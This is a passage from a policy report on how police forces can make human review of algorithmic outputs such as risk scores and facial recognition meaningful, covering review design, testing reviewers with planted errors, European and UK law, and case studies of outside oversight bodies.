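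Feedback affects whether reviewers learn from their errors, and police often get it for only one kind of error. An officer who stops the wrong person usually finds out within minutes, but if an operator rejects a correct match, the wanted person walks away and nobody learns of the mistake. Bail judges, by contrast, may hear about a person they released who went on to offend, but they never find out which of the people they detained would have stayed out of trouble. A judge who learns only of mistaken releases may become increasingly reluctant to release anyone.

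Relevant job experience may help. Captains whose last post involved assigning patrols were 21 percentage points more likely to ask for the reporting rate than those from administrative posts. The comparison was not randomised, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

The Northumbria researchers' warning about tools that are nearly always right may now apply to live facial recognition. At the rate the Metropolitan Police reported in 2025, an operator would see about 200 correct alerts for each false one, and in laboratory tests people miss more mismatched faces when mismatches are rare. Selten and colleagues note that automation bias has mainly appeared in fields with a long history of very reliable systems, such as aviation. The Dutch officers they tested in 2021 had no such history with the mock system, so their readiness to question it might not have lasted.

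## How to set up a review that can change the decision

A reviewer can correct a wrong output only if her force organises the work so that she can find the error and act on it. The force has to decide which outputs she checks, whether she forms her own view first, what other information she can see, how long she has, and what happens if she rejects an output. Experiments support some of these choices, but few of them involved police, so a force will have to test its own arrangements.

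### What to check, and who should check it

If software produces 1,000 outputs a month and a proper check takes 15 minutes, checking them all takes 250 hours, or more than one and a half full-time jobs. A force will usually do better to check fewer outputs properly and to choose them by what police plan to do. Someone should check before an arrest, a search, a home visit or a decision to withdraw protection, because an apology afterwards will not undo the harm. If a map only moves a patrol car from one street to another, an analyst can review it in a monthly check. Where delay is dangerous, as when a woman has just reported an assault, police can protect her first and review the score afterwards.

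Each new use of an output needs a new review, because a reviewer who approved using it to offer someone help has not approved using it to support a harsher charge. Forces may be tempted to label outputs "for information only" and skip the review. An analyst can pick a few of these outputs each month and find out what officers did with them. The analyst should also sample low scores, since otherwise nobody will look at the people the software missed.

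A force should choose reviewers by testing them on the kind of output they will check, rather than by years of service, which the passport officers' results showed to be a poor guide. Review work takes good people away from investigations, and small forces may have to share reviewers. The reviewer should not report to the commander who wants the arrest.

A second reviewer helps only if the two work separately. Suppose each catches 60% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, 16% of errors get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, 40% get through, and the force has paid for a second review that caught no additional errors. Adding a reviewer can also block more correct outputs. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of correct outputs, their mistakes are unrelated, and either can block an action, the force loses nearly 10% of those outputs.

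### Judging before seeing the output

Since an answer on the screen can sway a reviewer, one remedy is to have her write down her own answer first. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this and two similar remedies on people choosing ingredients for healthier meals with help from an AI system. Some participants had to decide before they saw the system's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions than designs that showed a suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants liked them less, though, and busy officers may feel the same.

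For a risk score, the reviewer can read the file and write down a risk level before seeing the score. For a face search, she can compare the candidates in random order, without seeing their ranks or similarity scores. For a summary of thousands of messages, reading them all would defeat the purpose of the software, so she might first read 30 chosen at random and note what they seem to be about.

A reviewer who must enter her own rating before seeing the software's score may type "medium" every time if she is in a hurry. She may also become attached to a wrong first answer. The Colombian captains who neglected reporting rates would have written down the wrong neighbourhood and might then have defended it. The system should therefore let the reviewer change her answer and keep both versions. After a few hundred cases with known outcomes, an analyst can see whether the reviewer or the software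 was right more often when they disagreed.

### Outside information and the time to use it

Like the hotline staff in Allegheny County, a police reviewer needs information beyond the output, such as the original crime report, the date of each record, and a way to call someone who knows the person or place. She should trace each piece of information to its source. Looking up more records intrudes further on people who may have done nothing wrong, so she should look only for facts that could change the decision.

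Some information makes a reviewer's judgement worse. In 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints that the same experts had judged to be matches years earlier. Four of the five changed their decision when told that the prints came from a notorious mistaken identification. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason not to tell a face examiner that a candidate has convictions for burglary. A force can have the examiner compare the images and a detective separately check the candidate's height, alibi and whereabouts.

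The force should measure how long these checks take. Suppose a reviewer has four hours for 40 flags, or six minutes each, but in tests she needs 15 minutes to find most errors. She can then check only 16 flags properly. The force should not treat the other 24 as approved, and it has to decide in advance what happens to them. No search should go ahead without a review, but a woman who may be in danger should keep her protection until somebody has read her file.

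Live facial recognition leaves no time for such checks, but the force can limit what officers do with an alert. It might let an officer approach the person and ask a question, but require the officer to look for other evidence before making an arrest.

### Refusing, giving reasons and learning the result

An officer who wrongly lowers a risk rating will have to explain the decision, while one who accepts a wrong rating can blame the software. Forms can add to this pressure by requiring a page of justification only for overrides. But an extra step doesn't necessarily stop people from overriding the software, at least where supervisors are willing to agree. In Allegheny County, staff still closed about a third of "mandatory" cases without an investigation.

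An officer who rejects the software's output after careful review should not be penalized if the decision turns out badly. This protection is not meant for officers who never opened the file, since some ignore software because they dislike it. The simplest way to treat accepting and rejecting an output equally is to ask for a reason in both cases.

Some evidence suggests that having to justify a decision helps. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students doing simulated flight tasks showed less automation bias when they knew they would have to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. A useful reason names a fact and its source, such as "the custody photograph shows a different man". "Professional judgement" is too general, because it could go on any form. Reviewers who must write 40 reasons a day will soon start copying them.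 The system should also record when the reviewer wrote the reason, so that nobody can improve it once the outcome is known.

Reviewers then need to learn whether their decisions were right. In other experiments published in 2014, David White and colleagues told people after each pair of faces whether they had answered correctly. Their matching improved, and the benefit carried over to new faces, mainly among people who had started out poor at the task. Reviewers in police work rarely get such clear answers. An analyst can follow up a random sample of both accepted and rejected outputs, but she should use existing records, because sending officers to watch people whom a reviewer has just cleared would defeat the purpose of clearing them. An arrest is only a proxy for whether a flag was correct, and it may have resulted from the flag itself.

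Reviewers who keep finding the same error need a way to get the software paused. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes OxRec, an algorithm that the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. An investigation found that it relied on outdated data and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year. The justice ministry told the service to fix the algorithm or stop using it. A probation officer could have corrected one client's score, but the same faulty model would have scored the next client. A police force can decide in advance what will trigger a pause, such as three errors with the same cause in a month.

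### Why the override rate is a poor measure

Managers like to count overrides because the software logs them automatically. In an invented example, two teams each review 1,000 yes-or-no outputs, 100 of which are wrong, and each team overrides 50.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 10 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 0 | 40 |
| Errors missed | 50 | 90 |
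| Wrong decisions after review | 50 | 130 |

Without review, 100 decisions would have been wrong. Team A reduced that number to 50 and Team B raised it to 130, even though both teams had the same override rate. VioGén's 95% acceptance rate therefore doesn't show whether review reduces or increases the number of wrong decisions.

The override rate also depends on how accurate the software is. If an update reduces the errors in 1,000 outputs from 100 to 10, a perfect reviewer's override rate will fall from 10% to 1%, and a manager may conclude that she has stopped paying attention. Setting a target would be worse, because reviewers told to override 10% of those outputs would have to override at least 90 correct ones.

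Override rates are still useful for spotting reviews that need a closer look. If a reviewer has not overridden anything for a year, or overrides low scores much more often for Black people than for white people, a supervisor should read some of that reviewer's files. But to find out whether the review works, she needs to know what share of errors reviewers catch and what share of correct outputs they wrongly override.

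### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A police force seldom knows which of its real outputs are wrong, but it can plant errors and see which reviewers find them. An analyst might attach someone else's arrest to an invented file, or add an unsupported sentence to a summary, and then mix these cases into the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests.

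Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, or 60%. Another 50 errors would probably give a slightly different result, so the analyst should report a 95% confidence interval:

$$0.60 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.60 \times 0.40}{50}} \approx 0.60 \pm 0.14$$

In the long run, the reviewers could plausibly catch anywhere from 46% to 74% of such errors. If another team catches 35 of 50, or 70%, the difference could easily be due to chance. Planting 200 errors would halve the width of the interval but take four times the work. The formula assumes that each case is a separate test, so it understates the uncertainty if one careless reviewer saw most of the cases.

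The test also needs outputs known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejects everything will catch all 50 errors. In the example of 1,000 outputs with 100 errors, a reviewer who catches 60 errors reduces the number of wrong decisions only if they wrongly reject fewer than 60 (one in 15) of the 900 correct outputs. The force may decide to give some mistakes more weight than others, since missing a woman in serious danger is worse than giving someone an unnecessary phone call.

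Planted errors can be too easy to find or too common. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If half the cases in a police test are wrong, reviewers may therefore catch a much larger share of the errors than they would in ordinary work.

A realistic test of live facial recognition would plant errors only as often as they really occur. At the Metropolitan Police's 2025 rate of about one false alert in 200, planting 50 errors would take about 10,000 alerts, or nearly five years at the force's pace. To finish sooner, the force would have to plant them more often and accept that its reviewers probably miss a larger share in practice than in the test. Frequent tests may at least keep reviewers looking. Airports have long used software that inserts images of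 weapons into X-rays of real bags and then tells the screener that the image was planted.

### When a planted case resembles a real person

A planted file can harm someone if information from it gets outside the test. Suppose an analyst invents a burglar called Daniel Reed, born in 1998, and a careful reviewer looks him up. If she finds a real Daniel Reed of the same age and adds a note to his record, he becomes a suspect because of a made-up file.

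The analyst should search for the invented name, date of birth, address and photograph before using them, and change anything that matches a real person. She should also give the reviewer test copies of the other databases, so that a search finds invented records. Computer-generated faces may still look like somebody, so photographs of volunteers are safer. Changing the name on an old case file is not enough, because a local officer may recognise the story.

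Every planted case needs a hidden label that stops the system from sending it to patrols, other agencies or the data used to train the next model. Someone who knows about the test has to be on duty throughout. If a reviewer approves a planted search, this person cancels it before anyone leaves the station, then tells the reviewer and removes the case from the queue.

Some tests should never use the live system. An analyst should not lower the score of a real woman at risk to see if an officer notices, or plant a false alert in a facial recognition van, where officers could stop a passer-by who resembles the photograph. A recorded video with volunteers can test the same skill. Planted cases should also include a mix of people. If every invented suspect is a young Black man, the test may reinforce an assumption that reviewers ought to question.

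### What European law requires

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess the risk of a person committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 lists nationality, place of birth, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. It bases the ban on the principle that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour".

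The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime already support that assessment. For example, police could not use software to pick out a man as a likely burglar from his debts, car and address, but if his fingerprints were on a broken window, they could use AI to help assess his involvement. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that, under the Commission's guidelines, the ban applies unless what is added to the profiling is real, substantial and meaningful. A sergeant's signature under the software's score is therefore unlikely to be enough.

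The ban does not cover place-based forecasts that do not profile individuals, predictions of administrative offences, or systems used exclusively for national security. A system that is exempt because it supports a human assessment counts as high-risk and is subject to other duties.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, stay aware of automation bias, override them and stop them. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, and generally to keep automatic logs for at least six months. An organisation that has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the supplier and the regulator.

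Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities where lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. A national parliament, though not an individual police chief, could therefore remove the rule for cases in which a wrong match may lead to an arrest.

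Article 26 requires police to get approval from a judge or an administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours, when they search recorded images for a particular suspect or convicted person. They don't need approval to first identify a possible suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, an exception that could cover many ordinary searches. Police must still document every search in the case file, and they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the search result.

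Most of this is not yet in force. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties for police systems until 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. A police system already in use on 2 December 2027 does not have to comply until 2 August 2030 unless its design changes significantly in the meantime, so a force could keep an unchanged system for almost four more years before Articles 14 and 26 apply to it.

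The amendment also weakened a training duty. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough, but now need only take measures to support that understanding. In the meantime, the older European rule against certain decisions based solely on automated processing still applies to police.

### What UK law and police guidance require

British police used to need specific legal authority before software alone could make a decision that seriously affected someone. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed this by rewriting part of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, and the new rules have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Police may now take such decisions without human involvement if they tell the person affected and let that person comment on the decision, contest it and ask for a human to intervene.

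Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, which include data about health or ethnicity and biometric data used to identify someone. Software may make a significant decision from such data without human involvement only if the person has explicitly consented or the law requires or authorises the decision.

A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement". The *Data Protection Act 2018* does not define this phrase, but it requires anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful to consider how far the decision relied on profiling. Ministers can add detail through regulations that Parliament must approve. If an officer approves every score without reading it, the resulting decisions may count as solely automated, and they could be unlawful if the scores used sensitive data.

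Police can withhold the safeguards when necessary to protect an investigation or public security, among other reasons. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The person affected may not know about the decision, and the review may happen after police have acted. In that situation, the reviewer is the only person who can correct a mistake, so she needs access to evidence beyond the score.

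The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives more detail in its draft *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which covers general data protection law and not the separate rules for police investigations. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* notes that a reviewer should have the training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, since the designer never sees the individual case. A court might well find these criteria helpful in a police case, but it would not have to follow them. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

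*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services from the London Office of Technology and Innovation (LOTI), recommends review that is "timely, meaningful, and competent". Timeliness matters most for police, because even a careful review comes too late to help someone officers have already searched.

The College of Policing also publishes professional guidance for police in England and Wales. *Data-driven technologies* (2025) brings the legal and ethical rules together, and the College expects forces to follow it more closely when a technology could have a greater effect on people. *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) covers choosing and testing software but adds no new obligations. The College's separate guidance on data ethics refers officers to the police chiefs' covenant on AI and requires an assessment of data protection risks where necessary.

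When the College consulted on its guidance, the anti-surveillance group Privacy International doubted that the guidance would lead officers to lawful decisions, because forces already seemed to be ignoring the laws it described. *AI in policing*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE, asks for human oversight that is "real, informed and supported" and for technical standards in codes with legal force. Until such standards exist, chief constables who want to know whether their reviewers catch errors will have to order the tests themselves.

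### A completed review record

The record below is for an invented case in England. Software has flagged a 19-year-old, Sam K., and a sergeant wants to visit Sam's home and put his photograph in the patrol briefing. The reviewer is an analyst who does not report to that sergeant.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and date | R-0417, Tuesday 6 October 2026, 10:05 |
| Proposed action | Home visit by two officers; photograph in this week's patrol briefing |
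| My view before seeing the score | Low to medium risk. The file lists one arrest for carrying a knife, in August 2025, with no charge. |
| Output | High risk of committing serious violence within 12 months. Last updated on 1 October. |
| Main inputs | The knife arrest; an assault in June 2026 |
| Original records checked | The custody photograph and date of birth show that police arrested a cousin with the same name. Sam was the victim of the June assault. |
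| Outside information | I asked his youth worker how he was doing before mentioning any concern. She said he started an apprenticeship in September and is afraid of the men who attacked him. |
| Evidence against my decision | An anonymous caller said in July that Sam had a knife. The call log contains no details that anyone could check, and there have been no reports since. The youth worker likes him and may not know everything. |
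| Time taken | 35 minutes; enough |
| Decision | **Do not act.** No visit and no photograph in the briefing. |
| Reason | The score relies on another man's arrest and on an attack in which Sam was the victim. The anonymous call is too weak to justify the visit by itself. |
| What would change it | A report from a named witness, or any other evidence that he is carrying a weapon |
| Corrections | Remove the arrest from Sam's record and run the score again. Check whether the software has confused other people with the same name. |
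| How Sam can respond | The officer investigating the June assault will tell him about the mistaken arrest record and ask if he has received threats. |
| Follow-up | On 6 January 2027, another analyst will check existing records for any new offence by Sam or attack on him, and tell me the result. Nobody will monitor him for this purpose. |

If Sam stabs someone in November, the sergeant will probably say the software was right, even though the knife arrest belonged to Sam's cousin. The record would let a supervisor judge the decision by what the analyst could have known on 6 October. The supervisor might still criticise her, perhaps for not trying to trace the anonymous caller.

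## What independent oversight can do that internal review cannot

The analyst who cleared Sam K. found that one arrest on his record belonged to his cousin. From that file alone, she could not tell how many other people the software had mixed up, or whether it made this mistake more often with Black people than with white people. Answering these questions takes thousands of records, including those of people the software never flagged.

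### What a single case hides

Suppose a police database contains 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people who will not commit violence in the coming year. The software wrongly flags 20 of the white people and 60 of the Black people. A reviewer receives those 80 files and may clear nearly all of them. But she has no reason to open the other 1,920, so she cannot work out that the error rate was 2% for white people and 6% for Black people.

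Missed matches are even harder to notice when reviewing a single case. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Essex Police paused live facial recognition in March 2026 after a study it had commissioned found that the system performed differently for Black people. At a setting that avoided false matches for Black people, it more often missed wanted people who were not Black, so Black people on the watchlist were more likely to be caught. An officer using the system could not have discovered this, because a missed match produces no alert to check.

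Review of place forecasts also leaves out what the system did not flag. A sergeant approves patrols for the red squares on the map, but nobody asks her about the blank ones. Residents of a blank square may have stopped calling the police, but someone would have to compare the map with hospital records or a victim survey to find out.

A reviewer also has to take the tool's existence for granted. She can decide that Sam's score is wrong, but not that the force should stop scoring teenagers or that the money would do more good paying for a youth worker. Andrea Headley raised this question at the National Academies workshop and pointed to research suggesting that mental health care, addiction treatment and affordable housing can reduce violence. A police chief does not control the budgets for these services, but a city council may control several of them.

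### Who looks from outside

Several kinds of outside body can examine police software. Their powers differ between countries, so the table gives only the usual pattern.

| Body | Access | Expertise | Independence | Timing | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Police databases, files and staff | Auditing and policing | Outside the chain of command, but often part of the same city government | During or after use | Usually none |
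| Police inspectorate | Records and staff in many forces | Policing; technical skill varies | Outside every force, though often staffed by former officers | Usually after a problem | Usually none |
| Data protection authority | Records it can demand by law | Data law | Separate from the police | Often after a complaint | Often, if the police broke data law |
| Ethics committee | Mostly what the police choose to bring | Mixed | Depends on who appoints the members | Can be before adoption | Rarely any |
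| Elected council | Police reports and public comments | Usually little technical knowledge | Answers to voters | Before purchase, if the law requires it | Yes, if it controls the budget or can pass a ban |
| Court | Evidence from the two sides | Law; relies on expert witnesses | Strong | After somebody sues | Yes |

These bodies cannot examine a tool they do not know about. The British government has a standard form for public bodies to describe the algorithms they use, but police forces do not have to complete it. Jorgensen and colleagues note that only two records from police had appeared by 2025.

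This report has already described the work of an inspectorate, a data protection authority and an inspector general in Birmingham, London and Chicago. The cases below add other types of oversight body and cover more of what happened after each one reported.

### Los Angeles and the parked police cars

In May 2018, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, a campaign group, published a critical report on predictive policing in Los Angeles and asked the inspector general to investigate, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can’t measure PredPol’s effect on crime*. The Police Commission, a civilian panel that oversees the LAPD, ordered a review that August. That month, the department also suspended the part of Operation LASER that gave people points and listed them as "chronic offenders".

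For its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019), the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General sent staff to eight police areas. Two did not use the points system at all, and five accepted names that officers had suggested informally. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had no points. The programme was supposed to concentrate on violent repeat offenders, but 44% of the people with a detailed breakdown of points had at most one recent arrest for violence.

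The database did not record race, so the staff looked it up for everyone on the active list. They found that 84% were Latino or Black, close to those groups' 83% share of arrests for serious violence. This gave the commission a comparison that nobody could have made from the database alone. The comparison does not prove that the list was fair, because arrests are a proxy and may contain the same bias.

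The review also checked whether police had spent as much time in the target areas as their records suggested. The department tracked its cars by GPS and credited each area with the hours the cars spent there. Three of the areas included a police building, so time spent parked outside it was counted as crime prevention. This parked time may have made up as much as a third of the hours recorded in 2018. PredPol had a similar problem. About three-quarters of visits to its squares in January 2019 lasted less than a minute, and the most visited square contained a police facility.

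Violent crime fell by 5% in LASER's target areas from 2017 to 2018 and by 4% elsewhere in the same districts. The target areas did better than their surroundings in seven districts, but the same or worse in six. The inspector general warned against drawing strong conclusions from these figures, because many other things affect crime.

Justice & Security Strategies, a research company that had helped design LASER, credited the programme with cutting homicides in one district by 56%, from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012. The company compared the district's violent crime with trends in 18 others, but it was evaluating its own work. It had also received about $413,000 of the roughly $900,000 in federal grants spent on the programme. The Office of the Inspector General knew of no evaluation of the other districts, although LASER had spread to 16 of the city's 21.

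The inspector general recommended tighter rules, better data and central supervision, but did not tell the department to close the programme. In April 2019, the police chief, Michel Moore, went further and told the commission that he would scrap the list of likely offenders, Police Magazine (2019) reported. However, when the inspector general presented the findings, Moore said he still believed that data-driven strategies improved policing, according to CBS News. The department stopped using PredPol a year later because, Moore said, the pandemic had hurt its budget.

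### New South Wales and a reform that failed

Police in the Australian state of New South Wales introduced the Suspect Target Management Plan in 2000. It was a policy, not software, but it worked much like a risk score. Police selected people, assessed how likely they were to reoffend, then watched them, searched them in the street or visited their homes. The plan gave officers no extra legal powers.

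The secret list stayed out of public view for 17 years. A researcher recalls in The Conversation that her 2017 study with Camilla Pandolfini first brought it to public attention. The study's figures came from 10 of the state's 76 local police commands. In those commands, 44% of the targets were Aboriginal and the youngest was 11, according to Towards Truth, an Australian website about law and policy affecting Aboriginal people.

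The state's police watchdog, the Law Enforcement Conduct Commission, opened an investigation in 2018. Its *Operation Tepito interim report* (2020) examined the records of all 429 young people placed on the plan over two years. The commission made 15 recommendations for reforming the plan but did not call for ending it. Police responded with a revised policy and a "toolkit" for young people.

The commission then checked whether the reform had worked, which few outside bodies do. The Law Enforcement Conduct Commission's *Operation Tepito* (2023) examined the records of all 133 young people managed under the new policy in its first six months. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander young people were still over-represented. Most of the 133 had complex needs that police mostly ignored. Some officers seemed unsure whether they were acting under the law or under the policy, which may have encouraged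 them to exceed their powers. Police also had no sound way of telling whether the plan reduced offending.

In October 2023, police told the commission that they had stopped using the plan on young people and would stop using it on adults by December. *Ending the STMP* (2024), by the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, which had campaigned against the plan for six years, points out that this decision allowed the police to avoid formal findings against them. The campaigners got the ending they wanted, but a formal finding might have helped people whom officers had wrongly searched seek compensation.

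Police said they were developing a replacement. The commission hoped it would keep better records and avoid the same bias in choosing people, but it had no power to approve the new programme in advance.

### Committees that can only advise

West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019, chaired by Marion Oswald, one of the researchers who had studied Durham's HART. The committee reviews the force's data projects, often while analysts are still building them, and publishes its papers. The chief constable does not have to follow its advice.

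The committee reviewed a model, part of a national programme funded by the Home Office, that was meant to predict who would commit serious violence with a gun or knife. Its developers had claimed a precision of up to 75%, but then found a coding error in the training data and reported that the real figure was far lower. They abandoned that version, and WIRED described the failure in August 2020 using papers the committee had published. The developers found the error themselves, but without the committee the public might never have heard about it.

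A committee of this kind depends on the police to bring it their projects. Its meetings about planned projects could not have revealed the Copilot searches that led to some of the same force's false claims about Maccabi's fans.

Cardoso describes how a police ethics committee warned in 2016 that the public had to be told how and why Avon and Somerset Police were making predictions. The warning had little effect, and the force and Bristol City Council went on to build models from data about more than 90% of the city's residents without telling them.

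### What courts changed in Florida and Germany

The programme in Pasco County, Florida, began in 2011. The sheriff's office gave people points for being suspects and for arrests, even if prosecutors had dropped the charges. Deputies repeatedly visited the people with high scores. In 2020, the Tampa Bay Times found that the programme had targeted nearly 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them under 18. Deputies also fined families for things like long grass and missing house numbers. A former deputy said the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved or sued.

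Four residents sued in March 2021, with help from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns for limits on government power. In December 2024, shortly before the trial, the sheriff's office settled the case. It admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights, paid $105,000 and agreed not to bring the programme back.

A supervisor reviewing one visit might have found a deputy politely asking a teenager where he had been that evening. The harm came from the number of visits and the fines that followed, and lawyers could show this by combining years of records. However, the lawsuit came about ten years after the programme began and depended on residents willing to challenge the sheriff under their own names.

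Police in Hesse, Germany, used Palantir software to combine information from separate databases and look for connections between people. In February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reviewed the laws allowing this in Hesse and Hamburg, rather than a particular search, and held them unconstitutional. The court reasoned that combining old records can reveal new and intimate facts about someone, so the analysis intrudes on privacy even if the police collected every record lawfully. A witness to a car accident could end up in the results. Police need a stronger reason to use such analysis when the law permits more kinds of data or more powerful methods.

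The court struck down Hamburg's law with immediate effect, before the city's police had used it. It gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to replace its own law and restricted use of the software in the meantime. An ethics committee could have made the same arguments, but Hesse would not have faced a deadline.

The ruling did not ban such software. Hesse changed its law and kept its system, and Bavaria began using its own Palantir system in 2024. The Society for Civil Rights, which had supported the original case, challenged Bavaria's law in July 2025. That November, Baden-Württemberg's parliament passed a law allowing its police to use this kind of analysis. The judgment therefore required state parliaments to set conditions for the software but let them decide whether police should have it.

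Courts can also side with the police. Jorgensen and colleagues report that in April 2026 the High Court in London dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy on live facial recognition because it found that the policy put enough limits on officers. A judge who finds a policy lawful has not decided whether it is good value or whether spending the money differently would catch more offenders.

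### Thirty people rate thirteen uses

Most of these bodies became involved after police had chosen a tool. Jorgensen and colleagues tested a way to hear from outsiders earlier, in a one-day workshop in the UK. The 30 participants were 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives who worked on racial bias, and four academics. In small mixed groups, they discussed 13 possible uses of AI, each described on an information sheet. The groups changed after lunch so that nobody worked with the same people twice.

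Each group could rate a use green (low risk, with minimal checks), amber (acceptable only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy), and wrote down its reasons. Not every group had time to rate every use.

| Use | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting who will reoffend | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Advising whether to continue an investigation | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Predicting who will become a victim | 0 | 3 | 2 |
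| Transcribing or translating statements | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Mapping crime hotspots | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Live facial recognition | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Summarising incident reports | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers write that participants rejected three uses outright, but their figures show that only the prediction of reoffending got a red rating from every group that rated it. The groups disagreed about the other two, investigation advice and victim prediction, and the average rating was worse than amber.

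Participants objected to predicting reoffending at all, not only to how police might do it. They thought bias was built into arrest records and asked how a prediction would prevent a crime. Some suggested asking instead what would help a person not to reoffend, such as housing or a job, which a reviewer checking scores one at a time never gets to do.

They were more positive about hotspot maps, because they saw planning where to send resources as a legitimate aim. But they did not want arrests to be the main input, and agreed that making more arrests was not a worthwhile goal in itself. They preferred to share the maps with other agencies that could deal with the causes of crime. For live facial recognition, they wanted police to look only for people wanted for serious crimes, and to check whether the watchlist itself was biased.

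Participants in this workshop about racial bias were more accepting of police technology than the police practitioners in a similar Scottish study. That may be partly because of who attended. Half worked for the police, and the organisers recruited mainly through a police programme on race, so they got people who were willing to work with the police. People who oppose police use of these tools under any conditions were probably missing, and one participant noted the lack of young people.

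The ratings are also less reliable than they look in a table. Four red ratings came from four groups of about five people, and all the groups discussed the uses in the same order. Community representatives needed more encouragement to speak at first, although many of the police knew no more about AI than they did. The researchers disclose that one of them was also working under contract for the Metropolitan Police, a possible conflict of interest. They warn police forces and companies not to cite the results as public approval. The workshop is better evidence that such a discussion can raise useful objections than it is of what the British public thinks.

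### Evidence and a vote before adoption

Green, whose criticism of human oversight appeared earlier, wants the main check to happen before an agency adopts an algorithm. The agency would first write a public justification. It would have to show that the use does not cross a "red line" by being so unjust that no amount of accuracy would excuse it. It would then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

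If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, Green would leave it entirely to people. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide with little human involvement. In the mixed cases, people would decide alone unless research showed that the algorithm improved their decisions. Checking a number plate against a list of stolen cars, for instance, needs little discretion. Deciding whether to visit a frightened 19-year-old needs a lot, so research would have to show that even an accurate score helped.

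The agency would also have to test whether people can catch the algorithm's mistakes. Green suggests testing members of the public in a laboratory first, because such experiments are quick and do no harm, and then testing the staff who would use the algorithm. If the agency adopted the algorithm, it would have to keep monitoring how staff used it.

A democratic body would then approve or reject the plan. Green models this step on a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to give the council a public report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, he suggests requiring the agency to hold a public comment period and respond to the comments.

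Independent oversight would make it harder to push blame down to junior staff. If a match led to a wrongful arrest, people could ask why the chief had bought the software and what evidence the council had received, as well as why a detective had been careless.

Council approval also has weaknesses. Most voters will never appear on a list of likely offenders, so they may support a tool that burdens a small group. Councillors may not notice that a vendor has quoted accuracy where precision matters. A small police department could struggle to pay for two rounds of experiments. Tests on members of the public might also lead a council to reject a tool that experienced staff would use well, as the hotline staff in Allegheny County did with theirs. Green's proposal needs courts or independent experts alongside the council to deal with some of these problems.

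### Should the police wait for a regulator?

England and Wales have no single body with the power to approve or forbid police AI. JUSTICE wants the government to create an independent one that would set compulsory standards, help forces test tools against them, and make sure the products police buy comply. It would include a citizens' panel or assembly. JUSTICE's model for this body is the Forensic Science Regulator, which sets standards for forensic work in a legally binding code and can change them without a new act of Parliament.

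Liberty's *Predictive policing* calls on ministers to turn PoliceAI, an existing body, into an independent regulator and to make independent testing compulsory before any tool is used on the public. The proposal would ban systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory, and give anyone affected by a decision involving AI the right to know about it and challenge it. Cardoso adds that the government should refuse to fund new technology until a force has shown that it works and respects people's rights.

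Both plans could create a conflict of interest. PoliceAI's job is to get useful tools to police forces, so as a regulator it might have to ban a tool it had promoted. The body JUSTICE proposes would coordinate innovation and procurement as well as oversight, so it could face the same conflict. Separating the staff who help forces buy tools from those who can ban them would reduce the problem.

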